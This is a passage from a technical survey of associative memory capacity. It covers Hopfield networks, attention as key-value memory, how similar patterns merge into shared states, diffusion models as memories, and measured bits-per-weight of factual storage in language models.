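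This is a problem because the memory needs a large $\beta$ to keep its patterns apart. Hoover and colleagues scaled the patterns so that two random ones have a squared distance of about one half. When the state is at one pattern, that pattern contributes 1 to the sum and each of the others contributes about $e^{-\beta/4}$. The 499 others together contribute about 41 at $\beta = 10$, far more than the correct pattern, but only 0.002 at $\beta = 50$. With 200,000 features, however, the approximation has random noise of about 0.05. This is much smaller than the 1 from a nearby pattern but much larger than the true sum when no pattern is nearby, which would explain why only cues close to a pattern work.

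*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) starts from a 2021 design by Krotov and Hopfield that adds a layer of hidden units and whose capacity is at most proportional to the number of those units. The paper proposes a version whose capacity is exponential in the number of hidden units. The limit of $nd$ bits still applies, so exponentially many memories in so few weights can't all be chosen independently, whereas the rows of $X$ can.

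### Softmax attention and linear attention

A language model's memory can also be a growing list or a fixed grid. As a transformer processes a text, softmax attention adds a key and a value for each token (a word or part of a word) to a cache, which it searches when processing later tokens. Each attention head is one of many such memories in the model. If a head's keys and values have 64 entries each, its cache grows by 128 numbers per token.

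Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out what happens without the softmax. For a query $q$, the output is then

$$\sum_p v_p\,(k_p \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_p v_p k_p^T\Big)\,q$$

The sum in brackets is Kohonen's matrix. The model can add each new key-value pair to it and then discard the pair. For the head with 64 entries, the matrix has 4,096 numbers, as many as the cache has after 32 tokens. After 100,000 tokens, the matrix is still that size, while the cache has grown to 12.8 million numbers.

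Practical versions, known as linear attention, first pass keys and queries through a function $\phi$ that makes their entries positive, so that the weights can be normalized as in softmax. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), by Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues, introduced the linear transformer and showed that it can process a text step by step with a memory of constant size. If $\phi$ uses random features, linear attention can approximate softmax attention in the same way that Hoover and colleagues' vector approximates a list.

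Schlag and colleagues tested how many pairs such a matrix can hold. They trained models to read a sequence of 20 to 600 random key-value pairs, with keys of 64 entries, and return the value for one of the keys. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Functions that expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 entries raised the limit to roughly the same numbers of pairs. Random features never brought the error to zero. Softmax attention did best, although it had trouble learning the task perfectly with more than 500 pairs.

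They attribute the limit to the shortage of orthogonal keys. This shortage restricts exact recovery, which matters for their test because it measured the squared error of the output. For top-1 retrieval, the threshold that Giorlandino and colleagues derived would allow about 350 random pairs in the best possible 64-by-64 matrix and about 110 with Hebbian storage. Both figures are rough at this size.

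The test also used values with a single 1, each in a different position. The outer product of such a value with a key puts the key in its own row, so the matrix was a slot memory with one row per value. With 600 random keys, the strongest wrong value would score only about 0.45, compared with 1 for the right one. Linear attention failed to produce clean outputs here, but the matrix still preserved which value belonged to which key.

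### Overwriting in a fixed matrix

A text can be of any length, so a fixed matrix will sooner or later hold more pairs than it can return accurately. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced plain addition with a rule that corrects what is already there. Before storing a pair, the model reads out the value $\hat{v}$ that the matrix currently returns for the key, and then adds only a fraction $g$ of the difference:

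$$M \leftarrow M + g\,(v - \hat{v})\,\phi(k)^T$$

The model computes $g$, which is between 0 and 1, from the current input.

In the worked example, we take $\phi(k) = k$ and $g = 1$ and divide by 4 when reading, as before. The grid with two pairs returns (1, 0, 0) for the third key. The rule subtracts this from $v_3$ and stores the rest, (−2, 1, 1). The third key now returns exactly (−1, 1, 1), but the first key, which returned (1, 1, −1) before, now returns (0, 1.5, −0.5). Storing the third pair has distorted what both older keys return, though each result still matches its own value best. As with bounded weights, subtracting the third pair's plain outer product would no longer undo its storage.

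In a second test, where keys could receive a new value partway through the sequence, plain addition failed and the correcting rule did best. The correcting rule also helped with real text. Schlag and colleagues trained models of about 90 million weights on Wikipedia articles and let them carry their memory along without a cut-off. The table gives test-set perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word (lower is better). Transformer-XL is a transformer that keeps a cache of adjustable length.

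| Model | Numbers in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, plain addition | 0.13 million | over 260 |
| Linear attention, correcting rule | 0.13 million | 29.4 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.13 million | 65.5 |
| Transformer-XL | 1.05 million | 30.1 |
| Transformer-XL | 6.29 million | 25.5 |

With equal memory, the corrected matrix was far better than the cache, which had to store about eight times as many numbers to match it. With 48 times as many, the cache was clearly better. Perplexity averages over all words, and predicting most of them doesn't depend on retrieving one particular item from far back, so these results measure recall less directly than the test with random pairs.

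Researchers have since proposed many other rules for updating a fixed-size matrix. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) classifies several of them by the local error each update reduces. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, describe a similar division between current architectures that retrieve from long contexts and those that compress the history into a state. Hybrid models combine layers of both kinds, so only part of their memory grows with the text.

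### What the equivalence leaves open

The update rule and attention have the same formula for any $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, including random ones, so this match doesn't show whether a trained head retrieves single items.

The capacity theorem doesn't settle this either, because it assumes random patterns, whereas training shapes the keys. Its guarantee is also weak at the sizes that transformers use. A head with 64-dimensional keys has $\beta = 1/8$. The theorem doesn't apply if those keys have a length of about 8, and it guarantees only seven patterns if they are three times as long. The actual capacity may be much higher, but one would have to measure it. Ramsauer and colleagues found that most of the heads they examined in BERT, an early language model, averaged over several positions.

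Whether a pattern counts as stored depends on where repeated updates end up, but a transformer layer applies attention only once. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is enough to retrieve a pattern that is well separated from the others. When keys are close together, a single update may stop far from any fixed point.

Even when an attention head selects a single row of the cache, that row represents a position in the current text, whereas facts the model learned in training come from its weights. The rows aren't always self-contained items, because after the first layer each position's vector includes information that attention has brought in from other positions. Deleting a row in one layer removes that row completely, but information about the text at that position may remain elsewhere.

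Rows can also be part of the trained weights. Ramsauer and colleagues propose layers whose stored patterns are learned, and Krotov and Hopfield trained a network of this kind on the 60,000 MNIST digit images. Its 2,000 rows started out random, and training adjusted them to reduce classification errors. With powers of 2 or 3, the rows didn't look like digits, and the information about one digit could be spread over several rows. With powers of 20 or 30, one row had to contain everything about a digit, and Krotov and Hopfield describe such rows as prototypes, blurred versions of a whole digit. But there were 30 times as many images as rows, so most images can't have had their own row at any power.

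## When stored items merge into shared states

The capacity limits for Hopfield networks are limits on how many random patterns can be stable at once. But a network also has stable states that match none of its stored patterns, and when patterns are similar, a single state can replace several of them. Whether an item keeps its own stable state therefore depends on its similarity to other stored items as well as on the load.

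### A majority vote of three patterns

When a large Hopfield network stores a few random patterns, it also has stable states that were not stored. One such state gives every unit the value it has in at least two of three stored patterns. To see why it is stable, we can call the majority value +1 at every unit. The three patterns then either all have +1 at a unit, or exactly one of them has −1. This makes four possible combinations, each occurring at about a quarter of the units.

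| Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Majority | Input to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |

Each pattern agrees with the majority in three of the four rows, so its overlap with the state is ¾ − ¼ = ½. The last column shows the input to each unit. With Hebbian weights, this is the sum of the unit's values in the stored patterns, each multiplied by that pattern's overlap with the state. Every input has the same sign as its unit, so no unit flips.

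This mixture state has energy $-\frac{3}{8}d$, compared with $-\frac{1}{2}d$ for a stored pattern. The network can't move between them because it would have to pass through higher-energy states. If it starts from a cue that resembles all three patterns about equally, it will therefore tend to settle in the mixture.

Mixtures can easily outnumber the patterns. Ten patterns form 120 sets of three, and each pattern in a set can be included as it is or with all its signs reversed, which makes 960 mixtures of three. With 1,000 units, nearly all of these mixtures are stable. The ten patterns are stable too, so at this load every item still has its own state.

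At higher loads, mixtures become unstable before stored patterns do. Most units in a mixture receive an input of only 0.5, half of what they would receive in a stored pattern, so crosstalk flips them more easily. With 100 patterns in 1,000 units, about 40 units of a mixture would flip at the first check, compared with about one unit of a stored pattern. Stable states that match no stored pattern are called spurious states. Pham (2026) notes in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that many spurious states in the classical network are mixtures of a few patterns.

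### From examples to a concept

If the patterns resemble one another, a mixture can displace them. Kang and Toyoizumi (2023), in *A Hopfield-like network with complementary encodings of memories*, calculated when this happens for examples of a shared concept. The concept is a random pattern that the network never stores. Each example is a copy of the concept with random errors, and its correlation with the concept is $c$. If $c = 0.4$, an example agrees with its concept at 70% of the units and with another example of the same concept at only 58%, close to the 50% expected of unrelated patterns.

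A rough estimate shows how even this weak resemblance builds up. Put the network in one of $s$ stored examples of a concept. That example contributes its own value, +1 or −1, to the input of each unit. Each of the others has an overlap of $c^2$ with the state, and its values follow the concept with correlation $c$, so together they contribute about $(s-1)c^3$ times the concept's value. At the units where the example differs from the concept, the two contributions have opposite signs, and the example loses if

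$$(s-1)\,c^3 > 1.$$

For $c = 0.4$, this happens at 17 examples. The estimate leaves out the random scatter among the other examples, which makes units fail with fewer examples. When there are few concepts, Kang and Toyoizumi's full calculation gives a limit of about $1/(3c^3)$ examples per concept, which is five for $c = 0.4$ and 333 for $c = 0.1$.

Beyond this limit, the network can no longer retrieve the examples, and with enough of them it retrieves the concept instead. Each example has an overlap of $c$ with the concept, so they all push the units towards it and their individual errors average out, which makes the concept in effect the majority vote of its examples.

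In Kang and Toyoizumi's network, each memory also has a second, sparse pattern, with perhaps 1% of the units active instead of half, and no correlation with any other pattern. The network adds the two patterns at different strengths and stores the sum by the Hebbian rule. A high activation threshold then retrieves the sparse pattern, and a low threshold retrieves the dense one. The design follows the hippocampus, where one region receives both a sparse and a dense version of the same experience.

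For ten concepts in 10,000 units, with $c = 0.4$ and the strengths that Kang and Toyoizumi mostly used, their formulas allow about four dense examples per concept but about 540 sparse ones. In simulations with 20 examples per concept, cues with 1% of their units flipped retrieved the sparse examples almost perfectly. At the low threshold, the same weights returned a state that differed from the concept in about 7% of the units. Whether an item can still be retrieved individually at this load therefore depends on whether we try to retrieve its sparse or dense pattern.

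The sparse patterns stay apart because Kang and Toyoizumi generated them independently. This amounts to assuming that some earlier stage has already separated similar experiences. Their results show that the separated patterns can stay distinct when stored in the same weights as the merged ones. Retrieving a concept from one of its examples was also easier than retrieving an example from its concept. When the network started from a concept, it reached a state whose overlap with the nearest of that concept's sparse examples averaged only 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. Storing the dense patterns at about half the strength raised this overlap to 0.64.

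### A prototype and two familiar dogs

Repetition and the storage rule also affect which items stay separate. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) simulated a boy learning about dogs. Their network had 24 units, eight for a dog's name and 16 for its appearance. They trained it with the delta rule, which, like the correcting rule for linear attention, stores only what the network doesn't already predict.

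In one simulation, the network received 50 dog patterns, each once and each with a different name. Every pattern was a distorted copy of a prototype, with a 20% chance of a flipped sign at each of the 16 units. Afterwards the network could complete the prototype from a part of it, and it responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distorted copy, although the prototype had never been an input. It had not linked the prototype to any name. The only visible irregularities in the weights came from the most recent dogs, because further training had not yet corrected them.

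These dogs had a correlation of 0.6 with the prototype. Kang and Toyoizumi's formula, which applies to large networks with Hebbian weights, predicts that even two examples of a concept this correlated with their prototype would merge into a shared state.

But two dogs remained individuals in another simulation. The boy repeatedly met a neighbour's dog called Rover and his grandmother's dog called Fido, and he also saw a new dog in the park each time, which his father called "dog". After 50 rounds, the name "Rover" retrieved Rover's appearance, "Fido" retrieved Fido's and "dog" retrieved the prototype. Each appearance also retrieved the right name, even though Rover differed from the prototype at only one of the 16 units. The delta rule had built strong weights from that unit to the name units that distinguish "Rover" from "dog".

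Rover's distinct name can't have been enough to preserve the memory of him, because every dog in the first simulation also had a distinct name. Rover also appeared 50 times, and McClelland and Rumelhart say that accurate retrieval of such similar patterns depends on the delta rule. The simulation used too few units and patterns to show how many individual dogs a larger network could keep distinct.

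Whether stored items blend also depends on the cue. In a third simulation, the network learned prototypes for dogs, cats and bagels, and the dog and cat prototypes had a correlation of 0.5 in appearance. The network completed all three correctly, but when given a fragment that dogs and cats had in common, it produced a blend of the two.

### How similar two patterns can be

Modern Hopfield networks can separate patterns that are much more alike. Krotov and Hopfield's version raises each overlap to the power $a-1$. Two images of 784 black or white pixels that differ in 112 of them have a dot product of 560, or 71% of the maximum. When the network is in one of these images, the other has 19% of its influence on the units if $a = 6$, but only about four millionths if $a = 38$. At a pixel where the current image differs from all the others, it would take six images this similar to outweigh it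 if $a = 6$, and roughly 250,000 if $a = 38$.

In *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity*, Bielmeier and Friedland (2025) measured how well networks with powers from 6 to 38 store handwritten digits from MNIST, which differ from each other by about 112 pixels on average. To separate the effect of similarity between images from that of correlations between pixels (neighbouring pixels in a digit tend to have the same value), they compared 53 sets of 50 digits with 50 sets of 50 random patterns. Each pixel in the random patterns was independent, but black and white were not equally likely. By varying this bias, they gave the random sets average distances between patterns from almost 0 to 392 pixels. The averages for the digit sets ranged from 30 to 190.

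For each set, they searched for the largest number of patterns that the network could store and retrieve without error after one update. This number grew exponentially with the average distance in both kinds of set. At the same average distance, the network could store slightly fewer digits than random patterns, and the gap widened at higher powers.

Bielmeier and Friedland attribute the gap to correlations between pixels. It may also arise because sets with the same average distance can have very different closest pairs. If pixels are independent and the average distance is 112, nearly all pairs fall within 30 pixels of that average, whereas two images of the digit 1 can be far more alike than a 1 and a 0. The closest pairs are the most likely to merge, especially when a high power suppresses the influence of more distant patterns. The results also cover fewer than 50 stored patterns at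 a time, so they provide little evidence about heavy loads.

For the softmax version, we can calculate exactly when two patterns merge. Suppose the memory contains only two patterns of equal length, a distance $D$ apart, and the state is on the line between them. Let $u$ be its position, with 1 and −1 at the patterns and 0 at the midpoint. One softmax update then gives

$$u \leftarrow \tanh\left(\frac{\beta D^2}{4}\,u\right).$$

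If $\beta D^2$ is 4 or less, repeated updates converge to the midpoint, even when they start at one of the patterns. Above 4, each pattern has its own stable state. At $\beta D^2 = 8$, each stable state is 96% of the way from the midpoint to its pattern.

The midpoint is the simplest example of what Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state, a fixed point close to the average of several patterns that are similar to one another but well separated from the rest. They prove that updates starting near such a state converge to it, so the state is stable despite its name. If no pattern is well separated from the others, there is a single fixed point near the average of all of them.

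Storing many items can have the same effect as storing similar ones. In an attention head with random 64-dimensional keys of length 8 and the standard setting $\beta = 1/8$, two keys on their own stay apart easily, since $\beta D^2$ is about 16. But when a key is used as the query, it gets only about 1,800 times the weight of an average unrelated key, so with 1,800 others in memory it gets just half the total weight. A second update would cut its share to a few percent, and the state would end up near the average of all the keys.

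Ramsauer and colleagues examined how widely the attention heads in BERT average. For each head, they counted the fewest positions whose weights add up to 90% and took the median over many texts. In a text of 512 tokens, heads in the broadest class would need more than 256 positions, and heads in the narrowest class would need 16 or fewer. The broadest class was common in the early layers. The middle layers had many heads in the narrowest class and many that would need 65 to 256 positions. In the last layers, most heads would need 17 to 64.

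These findings are from 2020 and may not hold for current language models. A wide spread of weights also does not prove that similar keys have merged, because a query that matches nothing in particular spreads its weight widely too.

### From stored images to new ones

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. *In search of dispersed memories* (Ambrogioni, 2023) showed that a model that does this perfectly for a finite set of training images is closely related to a modern Hopfield network. The training images are the stored patterns, and $\beta$ is the inverse variance of the remaining noise. The energy functions of the diffusion model and the Hopfield network have the same minima as the noise approaches zero.

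When the noise is strong, $\beta$ is small and many images share a minimum. If there are only two images, they have separate minima when the distance between them exceeds two standard deviations of the noise, which is again the condition $\beta D^2 > 4$. As the noise goes to zero, every training image gets its own minimum, however many there are. A perfect model would therefore only reproduce its training images.

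Real diffusion models use a neural network of fixed size, so the training images have to share its weights. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) trained such models on four image collections, using 38 training-set sizes for each, from two images to the full collection. They generated four times as many images from each model as it had trained on, then sorted them by looking for near-duplicates.

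| Class | Near-duplicate in the training set | Near-duplicate among the generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | yes | usually |
| Spurious | no | yes |
| Generalized | no | no |

A spurious image in this sense is one that the model never trained on but produces repeatedly, as if it were stored. One model trained on many shirts with two sleeves or none kept generating the same shirt with one sleeve. A spurious image need not be a mixture of training images, since Pham and colleagues define spurious states by their basins of attraction and make no claim about how the network constructs them.

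As the training set grew, the memorized share fell and the generalized share rose. Spurious images were most common at intermediate sizes, peaking at 4,896 training images for photographs of churches. The basins around memorized images also shrank, while generalized images had almost no basins. The same sequence appeared in a much simpler test using points on a circle. With two training points, the energy had a minimum at each. With nine, minima began to appear where there was no training point. With 1,000, the energy was low around the whole circle and no single point stood out.

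Krotov and colleagues describe generalization in these models as a failure to store all the data points as memories. Pham's thesis supports the comparison with capacity, because networks with more weights switched from reproducing training images to generating new ones at larger training set sizes. Generation ends at almost no noise, where the exact energy has a minimum at every training image and nowhere else, so the new minima must come from the network's limited approximation of that energy.

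The boundary between spurious and generalized images is less certain. A minimum with a small basin may appear only once among the generated images and so count as generalized. When Pham doubled the number of generated images, more spurious ones appeared near the peak, but the overall sequence stayed the same. For the large image generator Stable Diffusion, the evidence consists of a few hand-picked examples. Pham says the results don't prove that spurious states cause generalization.

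Overload in these models looks different from the sudden collapse of a Hopfield network with random patterns. Pham cites work by Kalaj and colleagues (2025) and by D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) on associative memories whose patterns come from a structured source. In those memories, new attractors can form near patterns the network never stored, while the stored patterns remain retrievable.

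*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026) reports a similar transition for models that generate text by diffusion. It measures the share of a text's tokens that the model recovers. This share drops for training texts as the training set grows. Beyond a certain training set size, it is the same for training texts and unseen texts, so recovering a text no longer shows that the model had stored it.

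## How many facts a language model's weights can hold

A memory of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ different states. Suppose it has to hold $n$ independent facts, each with $M$ equally likely answers. There are $M^n$ possible tables of answers, and if two different tables leave the memory in the same state, it will get something wrong for at least one of them. To answer every question correctly, it needs

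$$B \geq n\log_2 M$$

This counting bound applies to filing cabinets, Hebbian matrices and transformers alike, because it assumes nothing about how the memory stores the facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people. Each person has a randomly chosen pronoun (2 options), birth date (67,200), birth city (200), university (300), major (100) and employer (263). There are about $2 \times 10^{14}$ possible combinations, so each person takes 47.6 bits to specify, and a million people take 47.6 million bits, or about 6 megabytes. If each weight has 16 bits, a model needs at least about 3 million weights to store all of them.

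The bound applies to tables picked at random. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that no such bound on the weights can exist for a single fixed table, because a programmer could write the answers into the model's design.

A memory too small to hold every fact performs best when it stores the ones people ask about most. Nichani and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average loss, the usual training error, which is computed from the probability the model gives to the right answer. With $B$ bits, the loss is at least $\log M$ times the share of questions about facts outside the $B/\log_2 M$ most common. If the frequency of fact $i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, this bound shrinks like $B^{1-\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 1.5$, doubling the memory lowers it by only about 30%.

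### Feed-forward layers as memories

In a transformer, a feed-forward layer usually follows each attention layer. It has $m$ hidden units, and unit $i$ has a list of input weights $a_i$ and a list of output weights $b_i$, each of length $d$. For an input $x$, the layer returns

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\,\sigma(a_i \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. This looks like a slot memory with $a_i$ as a key and $b_i$ as the value that goes with it. But with one fact per unit, each fact would cost $2d$ weights. For $d = 1000$ that is 2,000 weights for perhaps 15 bits.

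Nichani and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that a feed-forward layer can do far better. If $md$ is at least $n$ times some power of $\log n$, with high probability there are weights that rank the right value first for all $n$ random keys. The layer has $2md$ weights, so the number of facts it can store is nearly proportional to its number of weights.

The idea behind the proof is to choose the input weights at random and then let every fact contribute to every unit's output weights:

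$$b_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p v_p\,h_q(a_i \cdot k_p)$$

Here $h_q$ is a particular polynomial of degree $q$. When there are enough hidden units, the randomness averages out and, up to a constant, the layer returns

$$F(x) \approx \sum_p v_p\,(k_p \cdot x)^q$$

This is a Hebbian memory that uses a power, like Krotov and Hopfield's. A higher power requires a wider layer. The full proof requires a more complicated version. No hidden unit is dedicated to a single fact.

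*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) puts the power of $\log n$ at 11. For a million facts, $\log^{11} n$ is about $3 \times 10^{12}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a layer of practical size, although the construction works better than its guarantee.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed this factor in *MLPs are Hebbians*. Each hidden unit in their layer multiplies two random dot products together, which squares the overlaps between keys, and the output weights are again a Hebbian sum. They prove that this layer can store $n$ facts with on the order of $n\log n$ weights. When each fact has a different answer, the counting bound requires $n\log_2 n$ bits, so the layer is optimal up to a constant factor if each weight has a fixed number of bits. In their tests, the best version of the layer needed 10 to 104 times fewer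 weights than Nichani and colleagues' construction for the same number of facts.

Garcia and colleagues also show that any feed-forward layer can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian sum over examples, with a correction for the overlaps between them. But this works for almost any large and varied set of inputs, even ones the layer never received in training, so we can't use it to identify which facts went into the weights.

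### A subject and a relation

Attention layers can store facts in their matrices too. After a head averages its values, an output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to $d$ dimensions. The product of $W_O$ and the value matrix $W_V$ is a linear associative memory that maps the vector of a token the head attends to onto a vector to add to the output.

To study how the two kinds of layer work together, Nichani and colleagues invented a task with $S$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation has its own set of at most $D$ possible answers. A prompt contains one subject and one relation at random positions among irrelevant tokens, and the model must produce the answer for that pair. For example, the subject "France" and the relation "capital" should give "Paris".

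Theorem 3 says that one attention layer can do this without any feed-forward layer. Each head attends only to its own share of the subjects and relations and ignores everything else. Its value and output matrices map each subject to the sum of all answers about that subject, and each relation to the sum of all its possible answers. Suppose the model knows the capitals and currencies of France and Japan. The layer adds what it retrieves for "France" to what it retrieves for "capital":

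| Candidate | From "France" | From "capital" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| euro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right answer is the only one on both lists. Up to logarithmic factors, the construction needs $d$ to be at least as large as both $R$ and $D$, because a vector of $d$ numbers must hold a whole list in superposition. The number of heads times the dimension of each head must be at least $S + R$, because a head of dimension $d_h$ can store lists for only about $d_h$ tokens. If there are at least as many relations as answers per relation, the total number of weights is about $SR$, the number of facts.

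In Theorem 4, the attention heads only find the subject and the relation and add their vectors. A feed-forward layer then uses this sum as the key for the fact. The keys of two facts about the same subject overlap by half, far more than random keys do, so the layer needs a fairly high power to keep them apart. It also needs at least as many hidden units as there are facts with the same answer, and $md$ must be at least about $SR$.

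A model can therefore store facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights. To test this, Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of many shapes on 1,024 facts, with 32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 answers per relation. They could replace feed-forward weights with attention weights and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as the model had enough attention weights to find the two relevant tokens. Across all shapes, the number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of weights.

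Allen-Zhu and Li got a similar result with deeper models. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, removing every feed-forward layer left the number of bits per weight unchanged. With only 100 appearances, removing them cut it by a factor of more than 1.5. So attention weights can hold facts as densely as feed-forward weights do, but they seem to need more training. (None of this says which layers an ordinary model uses when it has both.)

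### Answering from the relation alone

Theorems 3 and 4 show that suitable weights exist. Nichani and colleagues also analyzed gradient descent on a simplified version of their model, with orthogonal vectors, no softmax and many more subjects than relations. They proved that the model eventually learns every fact, but first passes through a stage in which its answer depends only on the relation. If asked for the capital of France at that stage, it outputs a random country's capital. They call this a form of hallucination.

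They show the stage in an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation. The loss first fell to $\log 8$, about 2.1, which is what a model gets by guessing among the relation's eight answers. It stayed there for a while, then dropped to zero. An attention head with softmax and random vectors behaved the same way. The model probably learns the relations first because each appears in a quarter of the prompts and each subject in only one sixteenth, so training adjusts the relations' weights more often.

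The counting bound for this task has two corresponding parts. The model needs up to about $RD\log_2(V/D)$ bits to store which answers go with each relation, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, and another $SR\log_2 D$ bits to store which of those answers is correct for each subject. During the plateau, it has learned the possible answers for each relation but not the individual facts, though its answers already look like facts.

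### What gradient descent finds

With random vectors instead of orthogonal ones, crosstalk also affects the learning itself. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, studied a transformer that reads a sequence of $L$ random tokens, one of which carries a marker. The model has to find the marked token and return the label that belongs to it. There are $V$ tokens, each with its own label, and the model sees $N$ training examples and takes three gradient steps. For a model without a feed-forward layer, they prove that it learns the whole table if, up to logarithmic factors,

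$$\frac{1}{VL^2} \geq \frac{1}{N\sqrt{L}\,d\min(d,L)} + \frac{1}{N\sqrt{Vd}\,\min(d,L)}$$

The left side is the strength of the signal that directs the attention head to the marker, and the right side is the noise. The noise shrinks as the number of examples or dimensions grows, so more of one can make up for fewer of the other.

For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest matrix that could hold the table has $d = 100$, or 10,000 entries, and training needs about 10,000 examples to include every token. These minimums satisfy the condition for sequences of up to about 300 tokens. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, the model needs either ten times as many examples or $d \approx 460$, which gives the matrix 21 times as many entries. The table is the same in each case, and the extra entries only help gradient descent find the marker.

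Three steps are very few, but Vural and colleagues saw similar scaling when they trained models until the error was low. They also prove a lower bound for all methods that use only gradients from the untrained model, so the trade-off isn't specific to their procedure.

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters as well. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, compared two optimizers on a single matrix, with random vectors and facts whose frequency is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The first step of ordinary gradient descent gives roughly a Hebbian sum in which each pair has a weight equal to its frequency. When we look up fact $i$, its own value scores about $i^{-\alpha}$, in units of the most common fact's frequency. The most common fact's value leaks in with a score of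 about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The right value wins only if

$$i^{-\alpha} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad i < d^{1/(2\alpha)}$$

For $\alpha = 1.5$, that is the cube root of $d$, so a matrix with eight times the dimension learns only twice as many facts in its first step.

Muon, an optimizer that has done well in training large language models, rescales each update to be about equally strong in all directions, which keeps common facts from dominating it. Kim and colleagues prove that its first step recovers about $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$ facts, again up to logarithmic factors. When $\alpha = 1.5$, making the dimension eight times as large gives 16 times as many facts. Newton's method does no better, although it uses much more information about the shape of the error.

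They also analyzed further steps under a simplified update rule. The number of learned facts is proportional to a power of $d$, and the table gives the exponent for $\alpha = 1.5$.

| Steps | Gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.91 |

Gradient descent stays three steps behind, and both optimizers approach the limit of order $d^2$ that holds for any matrix. In this model, the choice of optimizer affects how soon a matrix fills up but has little effect on how much it can hold. The advantage over gradient descent also depends on large batches, because with a small batch each step of either optimizer is limited to the facts in that batch.

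### Measured storage

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much trained models store by converting their loss into bits. A model scores all 8 bits for a person's employer if it gives the correct one a probability of 1, zero if it gives all 263 employers equal probability, and something in between for partial knowledge. The total also includes bits for learning which names occur, since the names came from a pool of 160 million.

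They trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with 1 million to 500 million weights. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in different wording, the models that had more than enough facts to learn stored about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. Models given facts totaling 1.8 bits per weight or less learned nearly all of them. With 100 appearances per fact, storage dropped to about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced storage, but rounding them to 4 reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

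Other text in the training data can do much more damage. When seven eighths of the tokens were useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts raised this to half. The weights had the same theoretical capacity in both cases, so the difference came from how well training used it.

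Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, later measured capacity with random data instead of facts. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained exactly 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. They counted how many bits shorter each training sequence became when compressed using the model, and added up the differences. As the training set grew, the total rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per weight for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added very little. One model with 6.9 million weights held 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 sequences.

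The 2026 conference version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the overall estimate at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per weight differ at least partly because they measure different things. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight for its transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. It reports 2.00 bits per weight for an adapter on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On several smaller models, the largest training set gave a reading of zero, because the measure counts a sequence only once the model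 can compress it to less than 704 bits. Those adapters had still learned something about the statistics of random tokens.

*Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) uses a stricter rule for counting facts learned from synthetic biographies. A fact counts only if the model gives the exact answer for at least four of five wordings, so partly learned facts are not counted.

Copying a single constant from earlier work is therefore risky. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates models' undisclosed sizes from their factual knowledge, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from Allen-Zhu and Li and from Morris and colleagues. The lower measurements from 2026 fall outside that range.

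### Bits per number

The table puts these measurements next to the memories from earlier sections.

| Memory | Bits | Per | How counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian matrix | 0.18 | matrix entry | Every key ranks its value first among $n$; the vectors are free |
| Best possible matrix | 0.72 | matrix entry | The same |
| Hopfield network, Hebbian | 0.14 | matrix entry | $0.138d$ whole patterns, ignoring the 1.5% of wrong units |
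| Hopfield network, best possible | 2 | matrix entry | $2d$ whole patterns, all exactly stable |
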